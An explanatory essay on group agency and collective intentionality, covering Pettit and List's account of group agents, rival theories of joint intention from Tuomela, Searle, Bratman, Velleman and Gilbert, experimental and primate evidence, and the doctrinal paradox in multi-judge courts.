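# Group agency and collective intentionality: how many people come to act as one agent

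## What it means for a group to be an agent

A group agent is a set of people organised so that the whole forms judgements, pursues goals and acts on them, much as one person does. People talk about many organisations this way. A sentence like "The company decided to leave the market" is ordinary in a business report, but it is hard to say what would make it literally true. The company has no brain of its own, some of its directors may have wanted to stay, and most of its employees probably heard about the decision afterwards.

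One answer is that the sentence is a figure of speech, useful but strictly false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a parallel example, the statement that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates ought to stay low. Few philosophers who work on groups accept this answer, partly because courts hold tobacco companies literally responsible. If the sentence is sometimes true, some fact about the company must make it true, and finding that fact requires a definition of an agent that does not assume a human body.

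### What an agent is

An agent is a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts to reach those goals as circumstances vary. The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates this in *Five elements of group agency* (2023) with a simple robot whose one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table, and when a bottle falls over, the robot registers the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, rolls towards it, grips it and levers it up. If a cup falls over at the far end of the table, the robot changes its movements to achieve the same goal.

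A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent, because the sun's changing angle is the only variation it copes with. The robot, by contrast, has purposive flexibility, the capacity to pursue a goal across significantly different situations by adjusting to each one. Pettit leaves it to intuition which variations are significant, so the definition is vague at the boundary. The definition also allows an agent to make mistakes, since it requires reliability only under normal conditions. Odd lighting may mislead the robot about where a bottle is, or the robot may knock a glass off the table while trying to right it.

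Pettit developed this definition with Christian List in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) presents their view as three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: the system has states that represent the world, it has states that motivate it, and it can process both and act on them. The same paper raises the objection that the robot is not an agent in the full sense. The objection has force if agency is supposed to bring responsibility, since nobody would blame the robot for a broken glass. Pettit's account of human groups does go beyond what the robot can do. A company can promise to deliver goods in March, and other people can hold it to that promise. The robot is best taken as an example of the minimum required for agency.

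Beliefs, goals and intentions are intentional attitudes. "Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose". The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. Collective intentionality is the capacity of several people to hold such attitudes together, as when two friends say "we intend to go for a walk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) also counts raising a child together, grieving for someone together and cheering for the same team as collective intentionality. It is much more common than group agency, because people can share an attitude without becoming a new agent, as the two friends do on their walk.

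### Three ways in which actions combine

Suppose several thousand people buy and sell wheat on the same morning and the price rises. Their actions together produce this one effect, though none of them need have intended it and most of them know nothing about one another.

In Pettit's example, bathers on a beach see a child in danger in the water, but none of them is able or willing to attempt a rescue alone. Everyone can see that the others want to save the child, that they could do so by forming a human chain into the water, and that enough people will join anyone who starts one. They form the chain and bring the child in. This is one action by many people, and it rests on a joint intention, an intention several people hold together to do one thing (the case of two people painting a house shows what that requires).

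A political party, a firm or a church is one agent made of many people. The bathers are not, because as a group they had a plan for only one situation. Pettit explains this by changing the emergency. Suppose the bathers had found a life raft nearby, or had met on a hike instead and seen the child stranded at the edge of a crumbling cliff. Nothing about how the bathers are organised determines what they would have done, or even guarantees that there is an answer. An observer could guess what plan such helpful individuals might come up with, but that would be a guess about the individuals.

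A firm has what Pettit calls a plan "for making plans". Its purposes outlast any single episode, and it has procedures for working out how to pursue them when conditions change. So there is a rough fact about how it would act in situations it may never meet, provided its organisation can handle them, and that fact stays the same when its staff change. One can sensibly ask whether the company that left the market would have stayed if a rival had gone bankrupt, and the answer depends on its targets, its forecasts and who has the power to approve an exit. If the bathers had founded a lifeboat club, with officers and rules for call-outs, similar questions about them would have begun to have answers too.

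A firm differs from a beehive in how its members contribute, though both are flexibly organised. Pettit accepts that a hive or an ant colony pursues goals in the manner of a single agent, finding nest sites and food and fending off enemies, but its members contribute more or less mechanically. People think of whatever they do for a group as their own action, which they may have to justify or excuse. A human group agent therefore depends on acquiescence, meaning that the members knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs. Pettit adds that acquiescence need not be voluntary. A worker who takes a factory job because the alternative is starvation still takes part intentionally, and still helps to make up the group agent.

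The members also need to know which goals and beliefs to act on in the group's name. For this they rely on an authorised voice, a person or procedure whose word they treat as settling what the group thinks and will do. For example, when a company's board resolves to leave a market, and the managers and staff treat board resolutions as binding, the resolution makes it true that the company intends to leave. A journalist who writes that the company is leaving is only reporting its intention and may be wrong.

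### More than a sum, yet nothing beyond the members

On a summative account of group belief, such as the one Anthony Quinton defended in 1975, a group believes whatever most of its members believe. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has produced a series of counterexamples, which are collected in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one, every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of what colleagues and students would say. Few people would report this as the department's belief.

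Gilbert argues that a group does not necessarily believe something just because all its members believe it and know that the others do. She imagines two committees in one company with exactly the same members. One is drawing up a dress code and the other is assessing the new telephones. All the members believe that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all of them know that the others believe it. The dress code committee may well hold this view as a committee, while the telephone committee has no view on clothing. Since both committees have the same members with the same beliefs, the members' individual beliefs cannot explain the difference.

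In the opposite kind of example, politicians who privately oppose a ban all vote for it under pressure from their constituents, and people might then say that the group believes in the ban though no member does. This is less convincing than the committee case, because one could reply that the politicians adopted a policy without the group believing anything. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple summative account against examples of this sort, but most theorists side with Gilbert.

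Intentions raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and who each know of the other's plan. They do not yet intend to visit it together. If they do come to intend it together, there are still only two people, and every thought involved occurs in one brain or the other. Any account of groups has to allow that a group's attitude seems to be more than a sum of individual attitudes, even though only individuals think.

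Sociologists studied this problem long before it had its present name. Émile Durkheim argued in 1898 that social facts need explaining through a collective consciousness, and pointed to people swept up in a mass emotion that their own feelings cannot explain. Max Weber, in work published in 1922, based his explanations on the attitudes of individuals, each of whom acts on expectations about the others. Durkheim's view, as usually read, leaves individuals too little control over their own minds. Weber's view has trouble accounting for people who rely on one another to do what they ought to do. He recognized that such people exist but did not regard their conduct as fully rational. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the label "collective intentionality" in its current sense in 1990, tried to accommodate both views. He held that "we intend" is a basic kind of thought that cannot be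 built from any set of "I intend" thoughts, but that it exists only in individual brains.

Much of the later debate relies on the idea of supervenience. A group's attitudes supervene on its members if those attitudes cannot differ unless the members or their organisation differ. Including organisation lets the definition cover Gilbert's two committees, which have the same members but different tasks. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit add that a group's judgement on a question need not depend on what the members think about that question. It may depend on their whole sets of judgements across many questions, so someone who knew every member's opinion on one point might still be unable to say what the group holds on it. The three-judge court is an example. List and Pettit conclude that group agency is not mysterious, although a group may hold judgements that do not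 match those of its members.

Realism about group agents is the view that some groups are literally agents. Deborah Tollefsen (2002) defends this view for certain groups in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, and List (2021) includes corporations, courts and states among the organised collectives that can function as agents.

Reductionism is the view that whatever a group does can be fully explained by its members' attitudes, actions and relations. A reductionist can say that a firm "wants" something, as long as a longer description of people could replace the remark without loss. Reductionists and their opponents can both accept supervenience, so it does not decide between them. They disagree about whether the longer description leaves anything out. The dispute is still open; in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Irina Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really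 exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved.

### Two tests of agency

Realists need a way to tell which groups are agents. List and Pettit look to functional role. On a functionalist view, a state counts as a belief or an intention because of what causes it and what other states and behaviour it causes, regardless of what it is made of. The company would intend to leave the market if something in its organisation, such as a board resolution and the budget that follows from it, arose in response to poor sales and then led managers to close depots, cancel orders and turn down new contracts there.

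Tollefsen uses a different test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which an agent is whatever people can best understand as one. Katherine Ritchie describes the test in *Groups as Agents* (2016), a review of Tollefsen's 2015 book of the same title. An interpreter assumes that the group is rational, works out which beliefs and goals a rational agent in its position ought to have, and checks whether these explain what the group does and predict what it will do next. If they do so consistently, the group is an agent. Tollefsen argues that people already understand one another this way, without any knowledge of inner workings, and that functionalism's requirements are too strict for many groups. Predictable behaviour is not enough, however. In Tollefsen's *Interpreting Organizations*, an agent must also have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which is a locus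 of authority and responsibility.

Ritchie finds two gaps in Tollefsen's book. It assumes this theory of mind without arguing for it, as Tollefsen acknowledges, and it does not make clear who the interpreter is. Two people may interpret the same company differently, yet there should be one answer to whether Ford believes that it should cut the price of its SUVs. An idealised interpreter who never makes mistakes would provide one, but relying on such an interpreter moves away from the everyday practice that Tollefsen started with.

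The interpretive test may also count too many things as agents. One could predict a good deal of human history by supposing that humanity as a whole intends to warm the planet, but humanity is plainly not an agent with that intention. List and Pettit can exclude this case because they require an agent's attitudes to fit the facts, cohere with one another and guide what it does, and people who shut down coal plants do not fit the supposed intention. Their requirement shows that the two tests are closer than the labels suggest, and List and Pettit also draw on Dennett. The tests will usually give the same result for an ordinary firm. They can give different results when a group's behaviour looks purposeful from outside but its inner organisation does not support that impression. Investigators can examine a group's inner workings more easily than a brain's, because organisations leave minutes,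 memos and witnesses.

Real groups make these questions more definite. Two people painting a house together have a joint intention with almost no organisation, so their case shows what intending together requires. On a three-judge court, judges who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent set of majority verdicts. Realists and reductionists can argue over an actual body, the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes financial reporting rules. Gulf Oil's part in a uranium cartel shows how roles, rules and policies turn managers' acts into a company's decision. Continental Airlines in 1995 shows how leaders and shared rewards can get thousands of employees to work toward the same goal. A navy ship's navigation team does goal-directed work that no single member fully directs. During the Cuban missile crisis, governments acted as single agents at some moments and failed to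 at others. Courts that try companies have to decide in practice what an organisation knew and intended. The United States meets enough of the conditions for agency to raise the question of whether a group agent could also be conscious.

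## Two people painting a house: what it takes to intend something together

*Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig 2007) begins from a pair of scenes that John Searle described in 1990. In the first, people sitting on the grass in different parts of a park run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. In the second, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet, whose choreography brings them together at the shelter. Only the dancers are doing something together. Since a film of the two scenes might show no difference, Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people intend. Each person in the first scene would have run to the shelter whatever the others did, while each dancer runs as part of something that all of them are doing.

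Some philosophers hesitate to take this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* mentions a tradition from Elizabeth Anscombe onward that explains intention through action rather than as an inner state. The entry also raises the possibility that people jointly do some things that none of them intends, such as causing severe environmental damage. It is disputed whether that is joint action or only the sum of many separate acts.

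Another possible answer is that the dancers make up a further being, the group, which has the intention. Searle would not accept a new mind every time people cooperate. Belonging to a group that intends something also doesn't commit a person to its aim. The United States may intend to win the space race and put money into physics for that purpose, while an American graduate student who works on rockets because of that money cares only about a career and a mortgage. People who act together do seem to be committed to what they are doing, so most accounts look for something in the mind of each participant.

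Suppose Nora and Paul are painting a house together. Two contractors who have never met could put the same paint on the same walls if a husband and wife who don't speak to each other each hired one, the wife for the mornings and the husband for the afternoons. What do Nora and Paul have that the contractors lack? Four answers have dominated the discussion.

### Doing one's part

On Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's 1988 account, Nora "we-intends" to paint the house with Paul if three things are true. She intends to do her part. She believes that Paul will do his part and that the conditions for success hold. And she believes that she and Paul mutually believe this. In Tuomela's later formulation, the two have a joint intention if both we-intend to paint the house and mutually believe that they do.

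Mutual belief is an endless series of beliefs. Nora and Paul each believe that the conditions hold, each believes that the other believes it, each believes that the other believes that, and so on. Common knowledge has the same structure, with knowledge in place of belief. The series is meant to be endless because shorter ones seem to leave gaps. Writing about shared experience in 1923, the phenomenologist Gerda Walther required each person to empathise and identify with the other's experience, and both to be aware of this, but she required no further levels of awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two people could meet all of Walther's conditions while one of them still didn't know what the other believed.

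An endless chain seems like a lot for two painters to keep in mind, and some doubt that they need it. *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* argues that people can be jointly responsible for what they do, and treat one another as partners rather than tools, without common knowledge of their intentions. Michael Bratman, whose account comes below, now requires only that the relevant facts be largely out in the open, so that each person could learn them from the evidence.

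Searle objects to Tuomela and Miller's analysis with the example of a class of business school graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that an invisible hand turns the pursuit of private gain into public benefit. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by being as selfish as possible. Each believes that the others will do the same, and they mutually believe all of this. The graduates seem to satisfy the analysis, yet they will be competing with one another, and it would be odd to say that they are helping humanity together.

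Searle thinks the analysis fails because it leaves out cooperation, which is hard to add. If Nora's part is just to paint the front wall, she can intend to do it while planning to hide Paul's ladder. If her part is her share of *painting the house together*, she can no longer plan to hide the ladder, but the definition then relies on the idea of acting together, which it was supposed to explain.

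Tuomela has replied that the analysis was never an attempt to build joint intention out of simpler materials. It sets out what a we-intention consists in, for people who already have a rough idea of a common project and of who will do what. This makes the circle harmless, though at a cost, because someone who wanted to know how joint intention arises from ordinary intentions has not been told. (A different way of defining one's part, through team reasoning, comes up in the case of Continental Airlines.)

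In later work Tuomela put more weight on a distinction between two ways of having an attitude. Nora has an attitude in the I-mode if she has it as a private person, for example if she wants a better-looking house and finds Paul's help useful. She has it in the we-mode if she has it as a member of the household, regards what the household has accepted as binding on her, and acts for reasons that its members share. The requirement of shared reasons seems too strict for many joint actions. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together although each finds the other's reasons unacceptable, and Nora and Paul can paint together although she wants to sell the house and he wants to stay in it. However, some motives do seem to prevent two people from sharing an activity, as they might if Paul joined in only to get Nora under his control.

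### "We intend" as a basic kind of thought

Searle took the business school case to support his view that "we intend" is a basic kind of thought. Wilfrid Sellars had already argued that individuals have we-intentions, which differ in form from other intentions. In Sellars's view, when two people we-intend to do something, there are two acts of intending with the same content, and no group mind. Many of a person's other intentions derive from we-intentions. For example, a chess player intends to move a pawn because of the intention that "we" play a game of chess.

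On Searle's account, Nora and Paul each have the thought "we are painting the house", and each derives from it a further thought, such as "I am painting the front as part of our painting the house". Searle illustrates the connection with two cooks making a hollandaise sauce, Jones stirring while Smith pours. Suppose that Jones intends only to stir and Smith only to pour, each so that the sauce gets mixed. Then each might just be taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing. Searle distinguishes cooperation from this by an intention to achieve something collective by means of one's own contribution. Ludwig is not sure that this formula excludes the opportunists, because they too expect that the two of them will mix the sauce and intend to bring this about by stirring or pouring.

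Searle also held that what a person intends cannot depend on whether that person is right about the outside world, so a brain in a vat, fed false experiences, could have a we-intention on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the everyday example of a man who thinks he is helping someone push a stalled car, when the other person is only leaning on it to stretch before a run. Searle's view naturally describes this man as having a we-intention but wrongly believing he has a partner. He would be surprised to learn the truth, while someone who meant to push alone would not.

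But then a we-intention is not yet a shared intention, and Searle does not explain what has to be added. It is not enough that the other people exist and have matching thoughts. In Ludwig's counterexample, Jules, Jim and Jill are inmates in three separate institutions for the criminally insane. Each dreams that an angel has assigned him or her a role in a plot to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge, with partners who must remain unknown. They escape and, by coincidence, plant explosives at three different points on the same day and set them off at about five in the afternoon. Their thoughts match, and all three help bring the bridge down. But they do not intentionally blow it up together, because they have no contact with one another and no good reason to think the others exist, unlike the dancers in the park, who had a choreographer and were in contact with one another.

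Ludwig has a further worry about a special kind of intending. Imagine that you are pushing a car and somebody comes along and helps. You now believe that the two of you are pushing it, and you accept the help. It is hard to believe that your intention has turned into a different type of mental state. Ludwig would rather find the difference in what people intend, and shows that the grammar of "we" is no obstacle. "We painted the house" has two readings:

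- For each of us, there is a painting of the house of which that person was the only agent.
- There is one painting of the house of which each of us, and nobody else, was an agent.

The readings differ in the order of "for each" and "there is", and neither involves a group that acts. The second is true of Nora and Paul, but also of the two contractors, who between them painted the house once. So two people can do one thing between them without intentionally doing it together, and the difference must lie in the painters' intentions.

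### Plans that fit together

Bratman's account, which he developed between 1992 and his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, starts with one person's plans. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) gives the example of someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan gives this person a reason to look for a plane ticket and rules out a trip to Paris on the same dates, but leaves open how to get from the airport to the sister's house. Plans are normally partial in this way, and rational planners are under pressure to fill them in. They have to find means to their ends in good time, keep their plans consistent, and not reopen settled questions without new information.

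Bratman's conjecture is that people who can plan like this need no new kind of attitude in order to intend something together. They need ordinary intentions with a suitable content, connected in a suitable way. The version of 1993 had three clauses, and by 2022 there were five. Applied to the house, they are:

1. Nora intends that she and Paul paint the house, and Paul intends the same.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention.
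3. Each intends that their detailed plans mesh and that they respond to each other as they work.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

The second condition rules out forcing the other person to take part. In Bratman's example, a traveller does not share an intention to go to Boston with someone he means to throw into the trunk of the car. The third condition requires that the two people's plans can succeed together. Suppose Nora plans to paint the house green all over and Paul plans to paint it purple all over. Both intend that they paint the house, but they have no joint intention as long as each insists on one colour regardless of the other.

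Plans can mesh without being identical or complete. Nora may plan to use a roller and Paul a brush, and neither need have thought about the window frames. They may even start with different favourite colours, provided that each intends their plans to end up compatible. In Bratman's view, a joint intention provides a framework for bargaining over such details, among other things. If both happened to want green, but each would have used their own favourite colour whatever the other wanted, they would not be cooperating. This is why Bratman requires that they *intend* their plans to mesh.

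Bratman then argues that these intentions produce teamwork without any separate rule of teamwork. Nora's intention includes Paul's painting. If Paul cannot reach the gutters unless someone holds the ladder, holding it is a means to her own end, and she would be irrational to ignore it. If he needs to carry the paint through the side gate, she cannot consistently plan to block it. The norms that govern her own plans therefore give her reasons to help Paul and to keep out of his way, and the same is true of him. The philosopher Abraham Roth agrees that partners must treat each other's plans as constraints on their own, but doubts that this requirement reduces to norms of individual planning.

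Bratman claims only that the five conditions are sufficient, and leaves room for other ways of acting together. To refute the account, a critic therefore has to find two people who meet all five conditions and still do not act together, or show that the conditions make no sense. Finding two people who cooperate without meeting the conditions is not enough. Most of the best-known objections try to show that the conditions make no sense.

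### Intending what is partly up to someone else

It is hard to see how Nora can intend that she and Paul paint the house, since whether Paul paints is up to Paul. Sellars noticed that people can only intend what they take to be at least partly up to them. He considered a solution that later writers would adopt, that one cannot intend *to* do another person's action but might be able to intend *that* it happen. Sellars thought this did not solve the problem, because to intend that a door be closed is to intend to do what is needed to get it closed. If Nora intends in this sense that Paul paint, she intends to do what is needed to get him to paint, which makes her a manipulator or a boss. Sellars remarks that people can be influenced just as sticks and stones can. His eventual solution was to include the condition in the content of the intention, so that each person intends that each of them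 act *if it is up to them*, and nobody claims control over anyone else.

*How To Share An Intention* (Velleman 1997) presents the sharpest version of the objection, which relies on a contrast between goals and intentions. Someone can aim at both a research fellowship and a visiting professorship for the same year, knowing that the two are incompatible, and let the institutions decide. But they cannot rationally plan to take up both, because a plan settles what will happen. Suppose two people decide to lift a heavy sofa together. If one has settled that they will lift it, the other has nothing left to settle. If each settles only whether to lift their own end, they share a goal, but neither has settled whether the sofa will leave the ground.

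Bratman replies that people can intend things that depend on facts outside their control, as long as they can predict those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to get a tan at the beach this afternoon and has good reason to expect sunshine. Nora is in one respect better placed than the sunbather, because her intention affects what she is predicting. Given the fourth condition, she can be confident that if she intends that they paint, Paul will intend it too, partly because she does, and that they will then paint. Paul can be confident of the same about her. Each of them affects whether they paint, and each can still stop it.

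Velleman concedes in a footnote to the published paper that Bratman had refuted the objection. He keeps only the milder point that "we" intentions present the puzzle of shared discretion in a new form, in which it can be solved. People often know very well what a friend will freely choose, so predicting a partner's behaviour need not be a poor way to treat them, though some readers may still feel that it is too much like forecasting the weather.

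Velleman's own solution locates the joint intention in what two people say to each other, rather than in either person's mind. One says "I will if you will" and the other answers "Well, I will if you will". If each were waiting for the other to *act*, neither would start. Velleman, building on an idea of Gilbert's, takes each to be waiting only for the other to be *willing*, and each remark supplies the willingness the other person needs. Together the remarks make a single public statement equivalent to "we will", much as one spouse can begin an anecdote and the other finish it. The statement also causes what it describes, because the speakers do not want to have spoken falsely. Critics have asked whether conditions that depend on each other settle anything, since two people who both held back would be just as reasonable as two who went ahead. Gilbert has denied that her own account depends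 on such conditional commitments.

Another objection to Bratman is that his account is circular. Nora intends that "we paint the house". If this means painting it *together*, in the sense that the contractors do not, then the first condition already contains what the analysis was meant to explain. Bratman answers that the phrase has a neutral sense. In that sense, two strangers on the same plane are travelling together to Boston, and the contractors are painting the house. The cooperative element comes from the other conditions, above all from each person's responsiveness to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether this works, because being responsive to someone in the right way may already involve seeing that person as a partner. Still, the neutral sense does seem to remove the circularity from the first condition, so a critic would have to find it in one of the others.

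### A commitment that neither can drop alone

On Friday Nora asks "Shall we paint the house tomorrow?" and Paul says "Sure". Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) that this exchange is enough to create a shared intention. On her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. Nora and Paul have each openly expressed readiness to commit the two of them, and this is common knowledge. They now have to act, as far as two people can, like a single person who intends to paint the house. People can also come to share an intention without an explicit agreement, as when Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased looks and start working out the details.

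Ordinary decisions commit people too. Someone who has decided to go for a swim has a reason to go, but can cancel the decision at will. A joint commitment is more than a pair of such decisions, because the parties make it together and neither can cancel it alone.

Gilbert defends the account with stories about what people say and how they react. In one, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop. Queenie slows down, Rom asks her to hurry up, and she apologises. Later she stops and says she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and to give as his reason that they are on their way to the shops. Gilbert infers that changing or ending a joint intention takes everyone's agreement, and that each party owes the others the actions that fit it. Because Queenie owes it to Rom in particular to keep walking, he has a standing that a stranger lacks to demand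 that she continue and to rebuke her if she doesn't. Having that standing does not mean that he would be justified in using it. If a rebuke would make Queenie gravely ill, Rom ought to keep quiet.

Suppose that at noon on Saturday Paul climbs down the ladder and says he has had enough. If their joint intention consisted of two personal intentions, it ended when Paul changed his mind, since anyone can drop a personal intention. Gilbert thinks no arrangement of personal intentions could explain why Nora feels entitled to object. On Gilbert's account, the joint intention is still in force, and Paul is violating it until Nora releases him from it.

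Gilbert goes further, arguing that a joint intention does not require matching personal intentions. Ned and Olive set out to hike to the top of a hill, but each privately decides to go only halfway and has not yet told the other. When Pam asks how far they intend to go, Olive says that they intend to go to the top. Gilbert finds nothing inconsistent in this. The case is less clear than that of Queenie and Rom, because one could equally hold that the plan had lapsed and that Olive was tactfully describing what it used to be.

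Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these obligations come from other sources, such as promises or a moral principle against letting people down after leading them to rely on you. He describes cases in which people act together but seem to have no such obligations. Two singers perform a duet after each has announced that they may stop at any time. One person joins in because the other has threatened to blow up his house. Two people carry out torture together. Some admirers of Ayn Rand cooperate while insisting that nobody owes anybody anything. Bratman adds that obligations often aren't needed to explain what people do together. A cellist keeps time with the violist because both intend to play the quartet and have the skill to do it.

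Gilbert answers several of these. She says the singers have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. The person under threat may be right not to turn up, but would still recognise the other's standing to complain. The obligations are of a special, non-moral kind, so even people with evil plans can have them. This makes her position consistent, but it also reduces what the word "obligation" conveys. We learn nothing about what a torturer should do, all things considered, from the fact that he owes another torturer his assistance.

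Gilbert's rule against leaving without the others' consent has found the least favour. If two colleagues meet on the way to a lecture hall and fall into step, it seems excessive that neither may turn off without the other's consent. The rule would also let one member of a large political community hold all the others to a social contract they wished to end. Gilbert does allow for background understandings. Queenie could have got Rom to agree beforehand that she might stop whenever she liked, and perhaps convention gives a similar permission to people who meet in corridors. However, the more cases need such a permission, the weaker the evidence that the rule is part of joint intention itself. Roth suggests a looser arrangement, in which any participant may revise the plan when circumstances change, and the others go along unless they think that participant has made a mistake.

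Gilbert's account also faces a circularity problem. Nora and Paul create their joint commitment by expressing to each other their readiness to commit, but a conversation is already something people do together. One reply is that joint commitments are built on a simpler kind of collective intentionality, present in any mutual understanding. But then joint commitment would no longer be the basis of everything people do together.

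### Evidence from surveys and from other primates

Gilbert says she bases her claims on informal observation, including observation of herself. Bratman looks at very similar examples and finds no obligation in some of them. The philosophers Gomez-Lavin and Rachar tried to resolve this disagreement by asking other people. *Normativity in joint action* (2019) reports six studies, the first experiments on these intuitions, and the results favour Gilbert. In general, the more closely people in a described case were cooperating, the more respondents judged them obligated to do what the common goal required.

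*Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (2021), by the same two researchers, then looked at which obligations people have in mind. Respondents' judgements did not support a duty to get the others' permission before leaving. Respondents seemed to expect only that someone who leaves will tell the others. On this view Paul may climb down the ladder at noon without Nora's consent, as long as he tells her he is leaving. This counts against Gilbert's rule on withdrawal and agrees with the complaint about the colleagues in the corridor.

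*Collective Action, Morality and Friendship* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar 2024) reports two further studies, on immoral cases. Respondents judged that partners had obligations to each other even when their joint action was wrong, as Gilbert had maintained against Bratman. The studies also found that people are more willing to describe friends as acting together, but do not apply different norms to them.

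Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, questions whether the findings call for a new theory. The findings do not settle the dispute with Bratman. Surveys show how people ordinarily think about acting together, and Gilbert's arguments rest on that, but Bratman's main claim is about what makes cooperation work. Interlocking plans could be what keeps the quartet in time even if every listener and player believed that the players owed it to one another to keep time.

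Researchers have studied the question through the behaviour of apes and infants. The anthropologist and psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that early humans acquired joint intentionality about two million years ago, when a change in their environment forced them to hunt together or starve. According to Spiegel's summary, wild chimpanzees coordinate their positions when they hunt monkeys as a group, but Tomasello thinks that each is trying to catch the prey for itself. The main evidence is that after the hunt each chimpanzee tries to grab the whole carcass, and the strongest usually gets the most. On this reading, the hunters resemble the picnickers running for shelter, not the dancers.

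A fight over the meat is weak evidence by itself, because bank robbers can carry out a robbery together and then fight over the money. Tomasello also relies on experiments that gave chimpanzees and human infants the same collaborative tasks, and Spiegel reports that these point to the same difference. On Tomasello's account, early humans who hunted together successfully came to share an understanding of what each role required, whoever filled it. He regards these role standards as the first social norms. If he is right, acting together came before at least some of the norms that now apply to it.

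The infants are a problem for Bratman's account. If they can share a goal before they understand that other people have minds of their own, they can hardly have intentions about other people's intentions. Bratman could reply in two ways. The complicated contents of these intentions may be implicit, and show only in dispositions such as helping a partner who is stuck or being annoyed with oneself for failing to. Also, since the five conditions are only meant to be sufficient, very young children may share an intention without meeting them.

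### From two painters to a department

Nora and Paul both want the house painted, they know each other, and they can stop and talk. Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, points out that theories built on duets and house-painting do not cover the "massively shared agency" of modern life, such as Wikipedia, which draws on multitudes of people. Gilbert believes that joint commitment can extend to whole populations. Bratman's 2022 paper leaves out larger groups, and his later theory of institutions is better discussed with the case of Gulf Oil.

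Apart from its size, a group poses another difficulty because it may have to work out what it thinks before it can intend anything. Velleman's paper opens with a dean who asks what the philosophy department intends to do about a vacant post. Each of the department's seventeen members may have a preference, but none is in a position to intend an outcome, because the decision belongs to the department. All four accounts describe what it is for people to intend something together once they know what they are going to do. They offer little help when members disagree about several candidates and the department must reach a view, then do so again next year without contradicting itself. The seventeen could jointly commit to abide by a vote, but they would still need a way of voting that gave the department consistent views.

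## Three judges and one verdict: how consistent people produce an inconsistent group

The philosophy department could decide each question about its vacant post by a majority vote of its seventeen members. This works well enough for a single question, but when several questions are logically connected, the department's answers can contradict one another even though each member's answers are consistent.

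Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager describe three judges deciding a breach of contract claim. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the parties had a valid contract (p) and the defendant's conduct breached it (q). The judges see the case as follows.

| | Valid contract? (p) | Breach? (q) | Liable? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
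| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the judges has made a logical mistake. Judge 3, for example, thinks that the parties never had a valid contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached a contract of the kind alleged. Yet a court that adopted the majority view on every question would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable for breaking it. This happens because different pairs of judges form the majorities on contract and breach. Judges 1 and 2 accept the contract, Judges 1 and 3 accept the breach, and only Judge 1 accepts both.

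The court can avoid the contradiction in two obvious ways. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and on the breach and derive the verdict from the results, so the defendant loses. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on liability, so the defendant wins by two votes to one. Kornhauser and Sager coined the term "doctrinal paradox" for cases in which the two procedures lead to different verdicts.

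The premise-based procedure can also go against the person making the claim. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, repeats an example in which a convicted person should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third rejects both. Two judges therefore think there should be a retrial, but neither ground has a majority, so a premise-based court would refuse it.

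### When the method of voting decides the case

Judges on the United States Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit faced the problem openly in November 2015. Hanover Realty had agreed to build a Wegmans supermarket on its land and needed permits. Village Supermarkets, which owned the local ShopRite, repeatedly challenged the permit applications. Hanover sued Village under antitrust law, arguing that the challenges were baseless and meant only to keep a competitor out. A lower court dismissed the suit, and Hanover appealed.

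The appeal raised two main questions. The first was whether Hanover had standing to bring an antitrust claim, since it neither competed with Village nor bought from it. The second was whether Village was immune, because the law gives broad protection to people who petition the government. Fuentes (2015), who wrote the court's opinion, thought Hanover had standing and Village was not immune. Judge Greenberg agreed about standing but thought Village was immune. Ambro, in *Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC v. Village Supermarkets, Inc*, disagreed with Greenberg on both points. He thought Hanover lacked standing because it was a landlord, outside the supermarket market, and that Village had no immunity.

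Two of the three judges therefore thought that the suit should fail, but the court allowed it to go ahead. Ambro treated his colleagues' view of standing as the law of the court and voted on immunity as though he shared it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit* quotes his explanation, in which he says that alone he would have ruled for Village, but "we need to act as a Court". If he had voted for the outcome he preferred, the court would have dismissed the suit even though a majority rejected each ground for dismissal. He argued that courts publish reasons so that their judgments will not be arbitrary, and that the reasons ought to support the result. Greenberg replied that two out of three is a majority, and that a panel should reach whatever result follows from its members' independent views.

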